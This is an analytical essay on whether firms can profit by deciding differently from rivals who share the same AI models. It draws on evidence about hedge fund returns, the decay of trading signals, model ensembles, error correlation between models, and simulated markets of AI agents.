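The estimates cover almost every possibility, from a large gain to a large loss.

| Comparison | Difference in annual return |
|---|---|
| Hedge funds, most against least distinctive fifth by correlation | +3.5% |
| Hedge funds, most against least distant fifth, adjusted for market risks only | +2.4% |
| The same, also comparing funds with similar characteristics | about −1.8% |
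| Mutual funds, 75th against 25th percentile of uniqueness, after fees | +0.4% to +0.6% |
| Commodity trading advisors, most against least distinctive fifth by correlation | −5% |

The 3.5% is the gap between the most and least distinctive funds. A typical fund that became one of the most distinctive might gain half of that. If half of this gain reflects skill rather than distinctiveness, about 0.9% a year remains. The same adjustment reduces the mutual funds' gain before expenses to roughly 0.3%. Half is only a guess, and the true share due to skill could be anywhere from none to all. For a competent fund whose unusual method is reasonably sound, a premium of 0–2% of assets a year seems plausible, and it is probably less than 1%. Where the common method works as well as momentum did for commodity trading advisors, being different can cost several times that premium.

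The savings from AI could easily exceed a premium of this size. The mutual funds' total expenses averaged 1.29% of assets a year. If a fund could halve them by automating its work, its investors would gain more than the 0.4–0.6% that investors got from a unique fund.

The range could also be wrong for a market that mostly runs on AI. The crowd in these studies was largely people using many different methods, and even now Morningstar finds fairly limited AI adoption across roughly 3,200 investment strategies it rates. If the crowd shared one model, its mistakes would be more uniform, which should raise the premium, but the model might also make fewer mistakes, which should lower it.

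The range is even harder to apply to other industries. A fund can tell fairly quickly from market prices whether its decisions are making money, while an employer may never find out that it rejected the right person. A percentage of assets also means different things in different businesses. Banks often earn profits of only about 1% of their assets, so an extra 1% would roughly double a typical bank's profit, but it would add little to the profit of a consulting firm, which has few assets.

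## How long could the advantage last?

An extra 1% a year is worth far more to a firm over twenty years than over two. The advantage can end in three ways. Rivals may copy the firm's way of deciding. The vendor may correct the shared model's mistakes, so the firm can no longer profit from them. Or the firm may run out of money, or its owners may lose patience, before the shared model makes a mistake big enough to repay the cost of being different.

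### Why copying leaves room for a minority

Rivals that copy a successful firm end its lead, but some firms may still profit from deciding differently. In the earlier contest between ten firms, two could profitably leave the shared model, but a third could not. As with the left- and right-mouthed fish, each way of deciding does better when it is rare, so neither takes over. If most lenders went back to loan officers, a lender with an AI model would find borrowers the others overlooked.

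Brisson notes that an advantage can also come from being new rather than rare. Copying can end such an advantage completely. Suppose a lender discovers that rent payments predict whether people will repay a loan. Once every lender uses them, they all make better decisions, but none is ahead, and the first lender has to find another advantage.

### How quickly do rivals copy?

In *Moneyball* (2003), the journalist Michael Lewis described how the Oakland Athletics baseball team won games cheaply by hiring batters who were good at reaching base, a skill other teams undervalued. Hakes and Sauer (2006) tested this in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis* by comparing how much teams paid for different batting skills with how much those skills helped them win. Their data, from 1999 to 2004, supported Lewis. Oakland had long profited from the mispricing, but the mispricing disappeared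 soon after the book came out.

Later studies disagree about that last part. One, summarised by Baseball Prospectus, looked at the pay of free agents, who can sign with any team. Those who reached base more often clearly earned more in only one year between 1996 and 2002, but in six of the nine years from 2003 to 2011. Holmes, Simmons and Berri, in *Moneyball and the Baseball Players’ Labor Market*, found no lasting change. Audette (2020), in *A Replication and Cross-Validation of Hakes and Sauer's "An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis"*, reproduced the original result but doubted that it held in newer data. Teams may also have overreacted. *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* suggests that when many teams chase the same skill, a manager who ignores the statistics can gain for a while.

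Better evidence comes from the stock market, where researchers can follow many methods at once. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines 97 characteristics that published studies had found to predict stock returns, such as recent price rises. For each one, it measures the return from buying the fifth of stocks predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst. In the original studies' data, this earned an average of 0.58% a month. The return was 26% lower between the end of those data and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

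Some of the first drop occurred because a few of the patterns had been flukes. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that flukes could explain, since some investors probably knew about the patterns before publication. Flukes therefore explain between 0% and 26%, so between 42% and 57% of the genuine return survived publication.

The decline was gradual. These monthly returns are calculated from McLean and Pontiff's estimates, which are imprecise for single years.

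| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Original study's data | 0.58% |
| First year afterwards | about 0.58% |
| Remaining time before publication | under 0.38% |
| First two years after publication | under 0.38% |
| Third year | 0.17% |
| Fourth year | 0.15% |
| Fifth year | 0.38% |
| Later | 0.24% |

Even after a journal had published a detailed explanation of a method, investors took about two years to reduce its returns further. The methods with the highest original returns lost the most, presumably because they attracted the most imitators. After publication, a method's returns also moved more closely with those of other published methods and less closely with those of unpublished ones. Investors who had been using an unusual method were now doing the same as many others, without having changed anything.

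Returns from AI may disappear faster. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, had GPT-4 judge whether news headlines were good or bad for American companies. They simulated a strategy of buying stocks with good news and betting against those with bad news. The strategy earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, because prices took about two days to reflect the news. But its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the volatility of returns, fell steeply.

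| Period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

The ratio halved roughly every year. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that investors were adopting similar tools, but note that changing market conditions could also have contributed. The timing is a reason for caution, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and much of the decline happened before most investors could have used it. However, the first figure covers only three months and may have been unusually high.

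*Trading with the Devil* (2025) reports a similar pattern for TimesFM, Google's AI model for forecasting series of numbers. Trades based on it performed steadily worse between early 2023 and early 2025, with no sudden drop when Google released either version. If adoption caused these declines, investors must have been adopting many similar tools, since no single release made an obvious difference.

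*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* gives a formula for how long a profitable trading signal lasts. A signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value, is

ln 2 / (*θ* + *δ*)

where *θ* is the rate at which the signal would fade anyway and *δ* the extra fading caused by AI investors who trade on it. The paper sets *θ* at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months without AI. With 70% of institutions using fairly similar AI systems, it estimates 18 months. These figures come from a calibrated model, not from observed trading.

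If an advantage fades at a constant percentage rate, its total value is its initial yearly profit times its half-life in years, divided by 0.69.

| Half-life | Left after three years | Total value, in years of initial profit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, as with AI-read news | 13% | 1.4 |
| 18 months, the model's estimate with AI | 25% | 2.2 |
| 58 months, its estimate without AI | 65% | 7.0 |

A firm that spent three years' worth of profit on finding a signal would more than double its money at the slowest of these rates and lose money at the other two. Faster copying therefore discourages firms from looking for new ways to be different, and it also shortens the life of those they find.

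In baseball and in news trading, those who decided differently were early adopters of a new statistical method, which then spread. A firm that decides without AI while its rivals use it is instead using a method those rivals have already tried and dropped. They could return to it quickly if they still had the staff, but much more slowly if they had lost those skills.

### What happens when the vendor corrects the model?

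Firms that decide differently profit from a mistake in the shared AI, and the vendor could end the advantage for all of them by fixing it. There is little direct evidence on how long a fix takes, but comparisons between successive models offer some clues.

Lopez-Lira and Tang compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-4 did better overall, especially on news of company insiders' share trades, where the stocks it picked did 0.14 percentage points better the next day than GPT-3.5's picks. On dividend announcements, the two were almost equal. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. A fund that profited because other investors misread insider trades using GPT-3.5 could therefore have lost much of its advantage as soon as those investors switched to GPT-4.

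GPT-3.5 was not significantly better than the newer model on any topic, so the upgrade introduced no obvious new weakness. But new mistakes about particular companies or unusual events might not show up in averages over whole topics.

Hansen and Lee's trading experiment suggests that some AI mistakes last longer than others. Claude 3.5 got its decisions backwards when red stood for good news, but Claude 3.7 did not. Both models ignored what earlier traders' decisions revealed about an asset's value. One upgrade would therefore have ended a firm's advantage from the first mistake but not from the second.

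How long the advantage lasts may depend partly on how easily the vendor can see its mistake. CrowdStrike's faulty update was easy to notice because it crashed customers' computers. A vendor of hiring software learns much less about its mistakes, because rejected applicants don't go on to do the job. It might first learn of a mistake when a customer's rival hires those applicants and does well.

Suppose a vendor releases a new version every four months, and each version has a 20% chance of removing a particular mistake. The mistake will then last 20 months on average. If the chance is only 5%, because the vendor has no data that would reveal the problem, it will last almost seven years.

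New models can also make new mistakes. A firm that has learned to exploit one known mistake has to start again when the vendor fixes it, but a firm with its own sound way of judging borrowers can profit from new mistakes without knowing what they are or changing its method. It will probably have fewer mistakes to profit from as models improve, though, even if more capable models have more of their remaining errors in common.

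### How long can a firm afford to wait?

Some of a shared model's mistakes are rare but very costly, so a firm that decides differently may have to wait years to profit from one. Suppose deciding differently costs a firm 2% of its starting capital every year. Each year, there is a 10% chance that the shared model fails badly, and the firm gains 30% when it does. Its expected gain is 3% a year, which exceeds the cost. But if the firm can afford to lose only 20% of its capital, it can wait only ten years, and there is a 35% chance that the model won't fail in that time.

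| Loss the firm can bear | Years it can wait | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3 | 73% |
| 10% | 5 | 59% |
| 20% | 10 | 35% |
| 40% | 20 | 12% |

This market has room for only one such firm. If two firms shared the 30%, each could expect to gain 1.5% a year, less than the 2% it would pay.

Owners also don't know the true risk of failure. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that the model has a 10% risk of failing each year, and a 20% chance that it will never fail. They then expect to gain 2.4% a year at first, slightly more than the cost. Each year without a failure makes it more likely that the model is safe, and after seven such years their expected gain falls just below 2%. It would be reasonable for them to give up then. But if the risk really is 10% a year, there is a 48% chance of seven years without a failure, so owners could easily give up even though they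 were right about the risk at the start.

Outside investors may leave even sooner. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models specialist funds that buy underpriced assets with other people's money. The investors don't understand the trades, so they judge each fund by its recent returns.

In one of Shleifer and Vishny's examples, an asset is worth 1, but pessimistic sellers have pushed its price down to 0.90, though the funds have put all their money into it. The sellers then become more pessimistic, and the price falls to 0.76. Anyone who buys now will gain 31% when the price returns to 1, compared with 11% at 0.90. But the funds have lost 15% of their money, and for every dollar lost, their investors withdraw another 20 cents. The funds therefore have to sell about 4% of their holdings when they would most like to buy.

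The investors are acting reasonably, because a loss could be due to bad luck or a bad manager, and they can't tell which. Secrecy makes this harder to judge, since a manager who hides a method from rivals usually hides it from investors too. The secrecy that protects a firm from copying can therefore make it more likely to run out of money.

Funds can partly protect themselves. In the same example, if the price has an even chance of falling further, the funds keep 13% of their money in cash. Some hedge funds also forbid withdrawals for one to three years, but Shleifer and Vishny say this is uncommon because investors don't want to be stuck with a bad manager. Even three years would be too short in the waiting example.

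New funds are the most exposed, because they have no record to reassure investors. *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* presents a model in which the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation. The average falls to 0.80 points for managers who survive a year. Trying to look competent could therefore cost a new fund most of the 0–2% diversity premium that seemed plausible.

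Most ordinary companies can wait longer than funds. Shareholders in a manufacturer can sell their shares, but they can't demand their part of the factory, so only its lenders can force it to sell assets. Shleifer and Vishny add that investors probably understand an industry downturn better than a fund's trading losses. Banks may be more like funds, since depositors can withdraw their money at any time.

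### Can the crowd break up without anyone changing method?

A firm may also lose its advantage because its rivals' decisions change, even if those rivals keep the same model and don't copy anyone. This happened in the freight market simulated in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. For 30 days, 50 AI agents each had one load a day to send with one of 20 trucking companies. Each agent ranked three companies, and the load went to the first with room for it. In the main version, all the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini.

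On the first day, the three most popular companies received 79% of first choices. By the last five days, this share had fallen to about 46% on average. It would have been 18% if the agents had chosen at random. In one run, the most popular company's share fell from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum allowed.

The first day's favourite lost customers mainly because capacity was limited. When a popular company was full, the remaining loads went to others, which gave unrated companies a chance to build a reputation. Rising prices sped this up. When prices adjusted only a fifth as quickly, the favourite kept more of its customers on the second day but ended the month with about the same share.

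This correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved their average gain from each load. A shipper that avoided the popular companies early on might have paid less, but the study didn't test a lone shipper doing this.

The simulation included agents with different instructions. In the last week of one run, agents told to put cost first paid an average of 0.50, while agents told to put reliability first paid 1.48, although a delivered load was worth only 1.2 to them. Reliability had no effect on whether loads arrived in this simulation, so the second group gained nothing by paying more. Agents on the same model can therefore get very different results if they pursue different goals, and the gap was still there after a month.

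Changing how the market worked made a larger difference than changing the models. When agents could see how much room each trucking company had left, the top three's final share was only 29%, and the shippers' average gain roughly doubled. With a mixture of GPT, Claude and Gemini agents, the share was 41%, which was not clearly different from the result with GPT alone. A platform that publishes how much room each company has left could prevent the crowding that benefits a firm that decides differently.

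These results depended on the market and the models. Under the main version's rules, some markets spread out while others stayed concentrated on a few companies. Claude agents never became very concentrated by the end of the month. All the agents also had the same instructions except for their stated priority, so real firms would probably crowd together less at the start.

The freight market could correct itself because agents that chose popular companies noticed when those companies became full and expensive. But if ten employers overlook the same good applicants, none of them sees the loss. The applicants may accept lower pay elsewhere, which benefits an employer that recognises their ability but gives the others no reason to change. An advantage from finding what others overlook may therefore last much longer than one from avoiding what everyone wants.

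### Which differences are hard to copy?

All of McLean and Pontiff's predictors used public data, so a rival could copy them from a journal. Those based only on market data, such as prices and trading volume, lost the most after publication, although not by a statistically clear margin. Private data should last longer. If a lender has records of how borrowers rejected by other lenders repaid their loans, a rival can collect similar records only by making similar loans and waiting. If those loans take four years to repay, the rival starts four years behind. The vendor can't learn from the records either, unless the lender shares them.

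Slow feedback also protects a firm, because rivals can't copy a success they can't yet see. However, it leaves the firm unsure whether its method works. A lender whose unusual loans take years to show results needs patient owners, and it could discover too late that the loans were bad.

A firm can keep its advantage for years by keeping its method secret. In McLean and Pontiff's data, an average of 56 months passed between the end of a study's sample period and the study's publication, and the investing methods kept about three-quarters of their original returns during that time. But rivals can learn a secret method by hiring the firm's staff or studying its decisions, and investors who can't see how a firm makes money may stop trusting it.

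Costs also deter imitators. McLean and Pontiff found that returns stayed higher for methods that relied on stocks that were expensive or risky to trade. But the firm already using the method bears the same costs, so it doesn't keep all of the remaining return as profit. Costs could also limit what firms earn from rare human skills. A rival that needs several years to train good loan officers can try to hire them away from the firm that has them. Their employer would then have to pay them more, so more of the gain from their skill would go to them.

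## Can a firm gain independence by mixing AI systems?

A firm that can't find or keep skilled people might try to differ from its rivals through the AI it uses. It could switch vendors, combine several models, train one on its own data, change the instructions or information it gives a model, or add randomness. Some of these methods mainly reduce the number of mistakes a firm makes. Others change which mistakes it makes, which is what a firm needs if it wants to win when its rivals are wrong.

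### Fewer mistakes or different mistakes?

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one decision, often by majority vote. If only one model makes a mistake, the others outvote it. This makes a firm's decisions more accurate, but not necessarily more independent of its rivals' decisions.

In the earlier contest for a split prize, nine firms used the same model, A, which was right 90% of the time. Suppose three other models, B, C and D, are equally accurate, and all four make independent errors. The tenth firm can choose between these systems.

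| The tenth firm uses | Its accuracy | Its accuracy when rivals err | It earns | Each rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, like everyone else | 90% | 0% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0.171 | 0.091 |
| A majority vote of A, B and C | 97.2% | 81% | 0.170 | 0.090 |
| A majority vote of B, C and D | 97.2% | 97.2% | 0.185 | 0.090 |

The vote of A, B and C makes less than a third as many mistakes as B alone, but the firm earns slightly less by following it. When A is wrong, B and C both have to be right for the vote to be right. Leaving A out of the vote solves this problem.

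The first ensemble is still better when mistakes are expensive. If every wrong choice cost a tenth of the prize, the firm would earn 0.167 with it and 0.161 with B. The first ensemble is also better for decisions that rivals' choices don't affect, such as predicting when the firm's own machines will break down.

The same thing happens when a firm averages scores instead of counting votes. If it averages the shared model's score for each job applicant with an equally accurate, independent score of its own, its typical error falls by 29%. But its remaining errors have a correlation of 0.71 with its rivals' errors, because half of each score still comes from the shared model.

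### What happens if every firm buys the same ensemble?

Hedden and Raghavan compared three ways of hiring in a simulation with 1,000 candidates. The candidates' true values were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture, all firms used the same estimate of each candidate. In polyculture, each firm had its own. In the third, all firms shared an ensemble, the average of the separate estimates from the polyculture.

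Hedden and Raghavan ran the simulation with firms hiring one person each in turn, and again with firms filling ten jobs each at the same time. They averaged 1,000 runs for each number of firms. Firms that shared the ensemble always hired the best people. Firms in the polyculture did almost as well, and firms in the ordinary monoculture did worse. The polyculture had the same information as the ensemble, but each firm in it used only its own part.

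In this set-up, hiring on a single shared estimate achieves on average about 89% of the improvement over the average candidate that the best possible hires would bring. An ensemble of ten estimates raises this to about 99% if their errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.4, which is roughly what researchers find between leading vendors' models, ten estimates would reach only about 95%, and adding more would hardly help.

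A vendor could sell such an ensemble to every firm. If all ten firms in the contest used the majority vote of A, B and C, each would earn 0.097 instead of 0.090. If one firm then went back to B alone, it and its rivals would each earn 0.098. The firm would lose the 0.08 lead that B gave it over firms using only A, because B's judgement is now part of the ensemble and B is right in only 32% of the cases the ensemble gets wrong. A firm using D, which isn't in the ensemble, would still lead, but by only 0.014.

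Shared ensembles therefore improve decisions but make it harder for firms to profit from being different. A firm that builds a better ensemble than its rivals has an advantage only until they can buy a similar one. To stay ahead after that, it would need a model or information that the shared ensemble lacks.

### How do the methods compare?

The next table gives the likely effects for a firm that starts with the same model as its rivals.

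| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy when rivals err | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's model | About the same, if the model is as good | Rises, but usually to little more than half of the model's normal accuracy | Switching and testing |
| Several vendors' models combined | Rises above that of a typical member, but not always above the best | Rises less if the rivals' model has a vote | Paying for every model on every decision |
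| Training on private data | Rises if the data are relevant | Rises if the data cover cases the shared model gets wrong | Preparing the data and training the model |
| Different instructions | Changes little | Changes little | Almost nothing |
| New information about each case | Rises | Can rise a lot | Collecting the information |
| Deliberate randomisation | Usually falls | Rises slightly, by luck | The extra mistakes |

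A firm can easily switch vendors, but the new model may make many of the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to vendors training on overlapping public text, testing against the same benchmarks, and sometimes building on the same underlying models. An update can also make two vendors' models more alike, even if the firms that use them change nothing.

Combining vendors' models raises the cost faster than it adds information. If *n* models are equally good, and each pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

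*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, so together they were worth 1.6. By this formula, the three forecasting models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, with their correlation of 0.77, are worth only 1.2. *Hidden Clones* (2026) used a different method on 17 models that answer questions about images, and found that they were worth fewer than three. With many models, the formula approaches 1/*ρ*, which is the same kind of limit as the variance floor for AI traders. At a correlation of 0.4, a firm could pay for a hundred models and get the benefit of no more than two and a half.

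The best direct comparison of methods comes from computer programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, using three kinds of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest. A typical program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91% of the time. This improvement was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed.

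They also compared groups whose members differed in one respect with groups whose members didn't. The table shows how much of the possible improvement three programs achieved by voting.

| What varied | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model therefore helped most, while changing the prompt hardly helped. The pair that failed together least often, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible improvement, and pairs of weak models did much worse. But no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems for which its programs passed the basic tests, and the strongest pair solved 97%.

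*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also found far more shared failures among 48 programs than chance would produce (429 instead of 115). Voting still made the results more reliable. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, averaging barely helped, because it can't cancel errors that models make in the same direction. On one set of questions, averaging 15 models' estimates would have reduced their bias by a factor of nearly four if the models had been independent, but it didn't reduce the bias at all.

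*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends choosing members of an ensemble by how much information they add, not just by their accuracy. A firm should also consider how much information a model adds on the cases that rival firms get wrong.

### Private data and different instructions

Training a model on private data is more expensive. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a firm cleans its data, uploads them to the vendor's computers, and pays one fee for the training and another each time it uses the model. The vendor controls the model and also holds the data meant to set the firm apart, so the firm has to trust the vendor with them.

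Training a model on a fairly small amount of data can change its behaviour a lot. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025), a model simulated what 929 people believed about which targets had security. Without extra training, it produced only 19 different combinations of beliefs, while the real people had 340. After training on a sample of the human answers, it produced at least 200. However, this measures how much one model's answers vary, not whether the model is right when a rival's is wrong.

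To correct a shared model's mistakes, a firm's data have to contain information about them. If a model wrongly rejects self-employed borrowers, a lender's records of self-employed people who repaid could correct it, but another 100,000 records of salaried employees probably wouldn't. Raghavan makes a similar point about AI developers, for whom data may be especially valuable if they contain something that competitors' data lack.

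New instructions are much cheaper but usually change a model's answers less. Raghavan gave six small models eleven different prompts for the word game Scattergories. Some prompts asked for creative answers that nobody else would think of. He also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. This produced 198 versions, which a standard sorting method still grouped perfectly by model, using only the differences in how they ranked their answers. In this test, two firms using the same model with different prompts would therefore have been more alike than two using different models. Raghavan cautions that these were low-effort variations, and that detailed instructions or personal information could have more effect.

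Instructions meant to make a model's answers different can also make them worse. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an open-weight model scored lower on competition mathematics problems when the prompts were more varied. A firm should expect more from giving the model new information than from rewording its instructions. For example, a lender could give the shared model an applicant's bank statements, which add facts that an instruction to "think unconventionally" does not.

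### Can a firm just add randomness?

If a firm reverses some of the shared model's yes-or-no decisions at random, it will sometimes be right when its rivals are wrong. Suppose the tenth firm in the contest uses model A but reverses 10% of the model's decisions. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, and it is right on 10% of its rivals' mistakes. It earns 0.091, slightly more than if it had copied its rivals, but they also earn 0.091. However many decisions it reverses, it never gets ahead, and it falls behind if wrong choices cost anything.

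A firm loses less by choosing at random when several options are almost equally good. An employer that tosses a coin between two applicants with nearly identical scores gives up little, and may avoid competing with every other employer for the same person. According to Hedden and Raghavan, the philosopher Kathleen Creel favours some randomisation in résumé screening for a different reason: to give more applicants a chance of reaching a human recruiter.

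Raising a model's temperature is a less precise way to get different answers. In Raghavan's game, it helped players with many competitors avoid giving the same answers, but it also led to mistakes such as "sandal" for a fish beginning with S. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) finds that raising the temperature often fails to make a model produce a wider range of good answers, and that training the model for variety works better.

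How much two runs of the same model differ by chance also depends on the task. On the competition mathematics problems, wrong answers were spread across many numbers, so repeated runs rarely made the same mistake. When small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, the errors in two runs of the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. Randomness made little difference there because the model tended to err in the same direction on each run.

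### Can one dataset produce models that seldom fail together?

A vendor could tackle the problem by giving each client a different model, trained so that the models rarely all fail on the same person. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether this is possible with a single dataset.

They consider a learning algorithm that produces *k* models for yes-or-no decisions. Its conjunctive error on a case is the chance that all *k* models get that case wrong. The algorithm is monoculture robust for the case if it keeps this chance below a chosen limit while each model remains accurate on its own. A weaker version limits only the average conjunctive error over all cases.

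The simplest method is to train each model on a separate part of the data. If each model has a 5% chance of misjudging a particular applicant, the chance that three models all misjudge that person is only about 1 in 8,000. But each part must be big enough to train a good model, so three models need three times as much data.

The main result is about training every model on the same data. Many learning algorithms make random choices, so a mistake can come from either the data or those choices. Training again with new random choices helps only with mistakes caused by the random choices. Cohen and colleagues therefore use "pointwise replicable" algorithms. If such an algorithm keeps its random choices but learns from a fresh sample of people, its decision about any applicant stays the same with probability at least 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is a small number (not a correlation).

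This sounds like a recipe for making models more alike. But it means that a decision depends mostly on the random choices, and the vendor can make new ones for each client. If a single model's chance of misjudging an applicant is *q*, and *q* is below one half, the chance that all *k* models do so is at most

(2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*

This holds with probability at least 1 − √*ρ* over the dataset the vendor happens to collect. If *q* is 5% and *ρ* is 1%, the expression in brackets is 0.2. Then, for at least 90% of possible datasets, three models all misjudge the applicant at most 0.8% of the time, and five models at most 0.03%. Identical models would all misjudge the applicant 5% of the time.

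The guarantee requires a lot of data. The amount that a pointwise replicable algorithm needs grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/*ρ*², which is 10,000 when *ρ* is 1%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that splitting the data is usually more practical, unless the vendor wants replicability for some other reason.

No method can make up for information missing from the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group of good borrowers. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, in which case every model may reject the whole group. With 3,000 people the chance is 5%, and with 5,000 it is 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a vendor must collect more data to make joint failures rarer.

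Building all the models on one large pretrained model also makes them more likely to fail together. For example, half of the available base models might be perfect on a certain kind of case, while the other half lead to mistakes 40% of the time. If two firms choose their base models independently, both fail 4% of the time. If they share a base model, both fail 8% of the time, even though each firm's model is as accurate as before.

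The theory also assumes that every case has a fixed right answer, which is doubtful for hiring. Cohen and colleagues prove results about learning algorithms but do not test these results on commercial models.

If vendors did adopt these methods, applicants would benefit more than firms that try to stand out. A firm gains an edge if it alone gets a different version of the common model, but that edge shrinks if every client gets a different version, because the clients no longer all make the same mistake.

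### Do varied models make varied decisions?

A firm or market can have several models and still get most of its decisions from one. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) simulated a stock market with 15 AI agents. Five ran on Llama 3.1, five on Qwen 2.5 and five on Mistral, all small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each agent could buy, sell or do nothing.

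In one experiment, Li and Bandyopadhyay tested two versions of a company's announcement that it was cutting a fifth of its workforce, running 30 markets with each. One version was factual, and the other also explained the consequences and described how other traders had reacted.

| Model family | Agents that traded, factual version | Share of orders | Agents that traded, explanatory version | Share of orders |
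|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.0% | 17.5% | 74.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen | 48.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 30.8% |
| Llama | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.3% | 11.8% |

Mistral always ran a third of the agents, but the rewording raised its share of orders from 17.5% to 57.4%. Its agents placed only buy orders after this announcement, so the market went from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders. In a similar experiment with news about a share issue, the wording also greatly changed which models traded, but the changes cancelled out, leaving 29 net sell orders with one version and 26 with the other.

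Li and Bandyopadhyay then tested six new announcements, using 1,500 pairs of markets for each. Each announcement had two versions with the same facts, but one version added a favourable and an unfavourable comment. On average, the comments shifted 21% of orders from some model families to others, and 14% in a repeat test with different wording. The same families gained orders in both tests for only three of the six announcements, so a firm could not easily predict which models would gain orders.

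These models are much weaker than the ones firms use today, and newer models may react less to wording. The explanatory version of the layoff news also contained claims that a sensible trader might act on. The assets had no known real value, so the experiments can't show whether the shifts made anyone's decisions worse.

A firm that mixes AI models can still make the same decisions as its rivals if the model they share determines the outcome. Suppose a lender runs three models, including the one its rivals use, and follows whichever is most confident. If the shared model is the most confident about self-employed applicants, the lender will reject the same ones as its rivals, even though it also pays for two other models.

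### What should a firm measure?

A firm should compare the final decisions of its whole system, including any voting rule or human review, with those of the models its rivals probably use. It can do this by running popular models on its own past cases. Suppose that, on 1,000 cases with known outcomes, a popular model got 100 wrong, the firm's system got 150 wrong, and both were wrong on 60.

The firm's mixture and the common model are both wrong on 60 cases. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 15, so the mixture shares many of the common model's mistakes. But the firm is right on the other 40 of the common model's 100 mistakes, and wrong on 90 cases that the common model gets right. In a contest for a split prize against nine rivals using the common model, the firm's lead is 0.040 − 0.090/9 = 0.03 per contest. Against a single such rival, it would be behind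 by 0.05.

The firm should therefore track how often it is right when its rivals are wrong, and how often they are right when it is wrong, rather than how many vendors it uses. If its rivals use several models, it should compare itself with all of them together.

A firm should also test unusual cases separately, because two systems that seem independent on a few hundred ordinary cases could still fail together on an unusual one. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, programs failed together even more often on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones. Failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic mistake.

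The hardest part is finding out how rejected applicants would have done. A lender could approve a small random sample of them and accept some losses. It could also use that sample to check whether the common model was wrong about the same people. The lender would have to repeat the comparison whenever it or a vendor updates a model, because the new version may make different mistakes.

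## Would human managers or firms that mix AI systems earn the advantage?

Once a firm knows which cases the common model gets wrong, it can test its own staff and a second AI system on those cases. In the contest for a split prize, where nine rivals share a model that is right 90% of the time, the tenth firm earns on average

0.1 × (its accuracy) + 0.09 × (its accuracy when rivals err)

Suppose the firm relies on a person who is right 60% of the time and whose errors are independent of the model's. The person is then also right on 60% of the model's misses, so the firm earns 0.060 + 0.054 = 0.114. If the firm instead buys a second AI system that is as accurate as the first but right on only 30% of the first one's misses, it earns 0.090 + 0.027 = 0.117. The firm wins alone twice as often with the person, in 6% of contests against 3%, but it shares the prize far more often with the second AI.

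A small change in either one's accuracy would make the person do better than the second AI. This happens if the second AI is right on less than about 27% of the shared model's misses, or if the person's accuracy is above about 62%.

| Second AI's accuracy when rivals err | It earns | Accuracy an independent person needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.099 | 52% |
| 20% | 0.108 | 57% |
| 30% | 0.117 | 62% |
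| 50% | 0.135 | 71% |
| 70% | 0.153 | 81% |

In the tests described earlier, a model's accuracy on cases another model got wrong was 55–60% of its usual accuracy. A second AI that is usually right 90% of the time would therefore be right in about 50% of those cases. This makes the 30% figure fairly pessimistic, and a person would more likely need to be right about 71% of the time.

Penalties for wrong choices also favour the second AI. If each wrong choice costs a tenth of the prize, the person in the first example earns 0.074 and the second AI earns 0.107. Having more rivals on the shared model favours the person, because a shared prize is then split more ways. With ten such rivals instead of nine, the person and the second AI earn the same. With 99, the person earns 0.065 and the second AI earns 0.039.

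### What happens when rivals buy the second AI too?

Rivals can buy the second AI as easily as the first firm did. If they keep switching as long as it pays, the market settles with five firms on each model, each earning 0.093.

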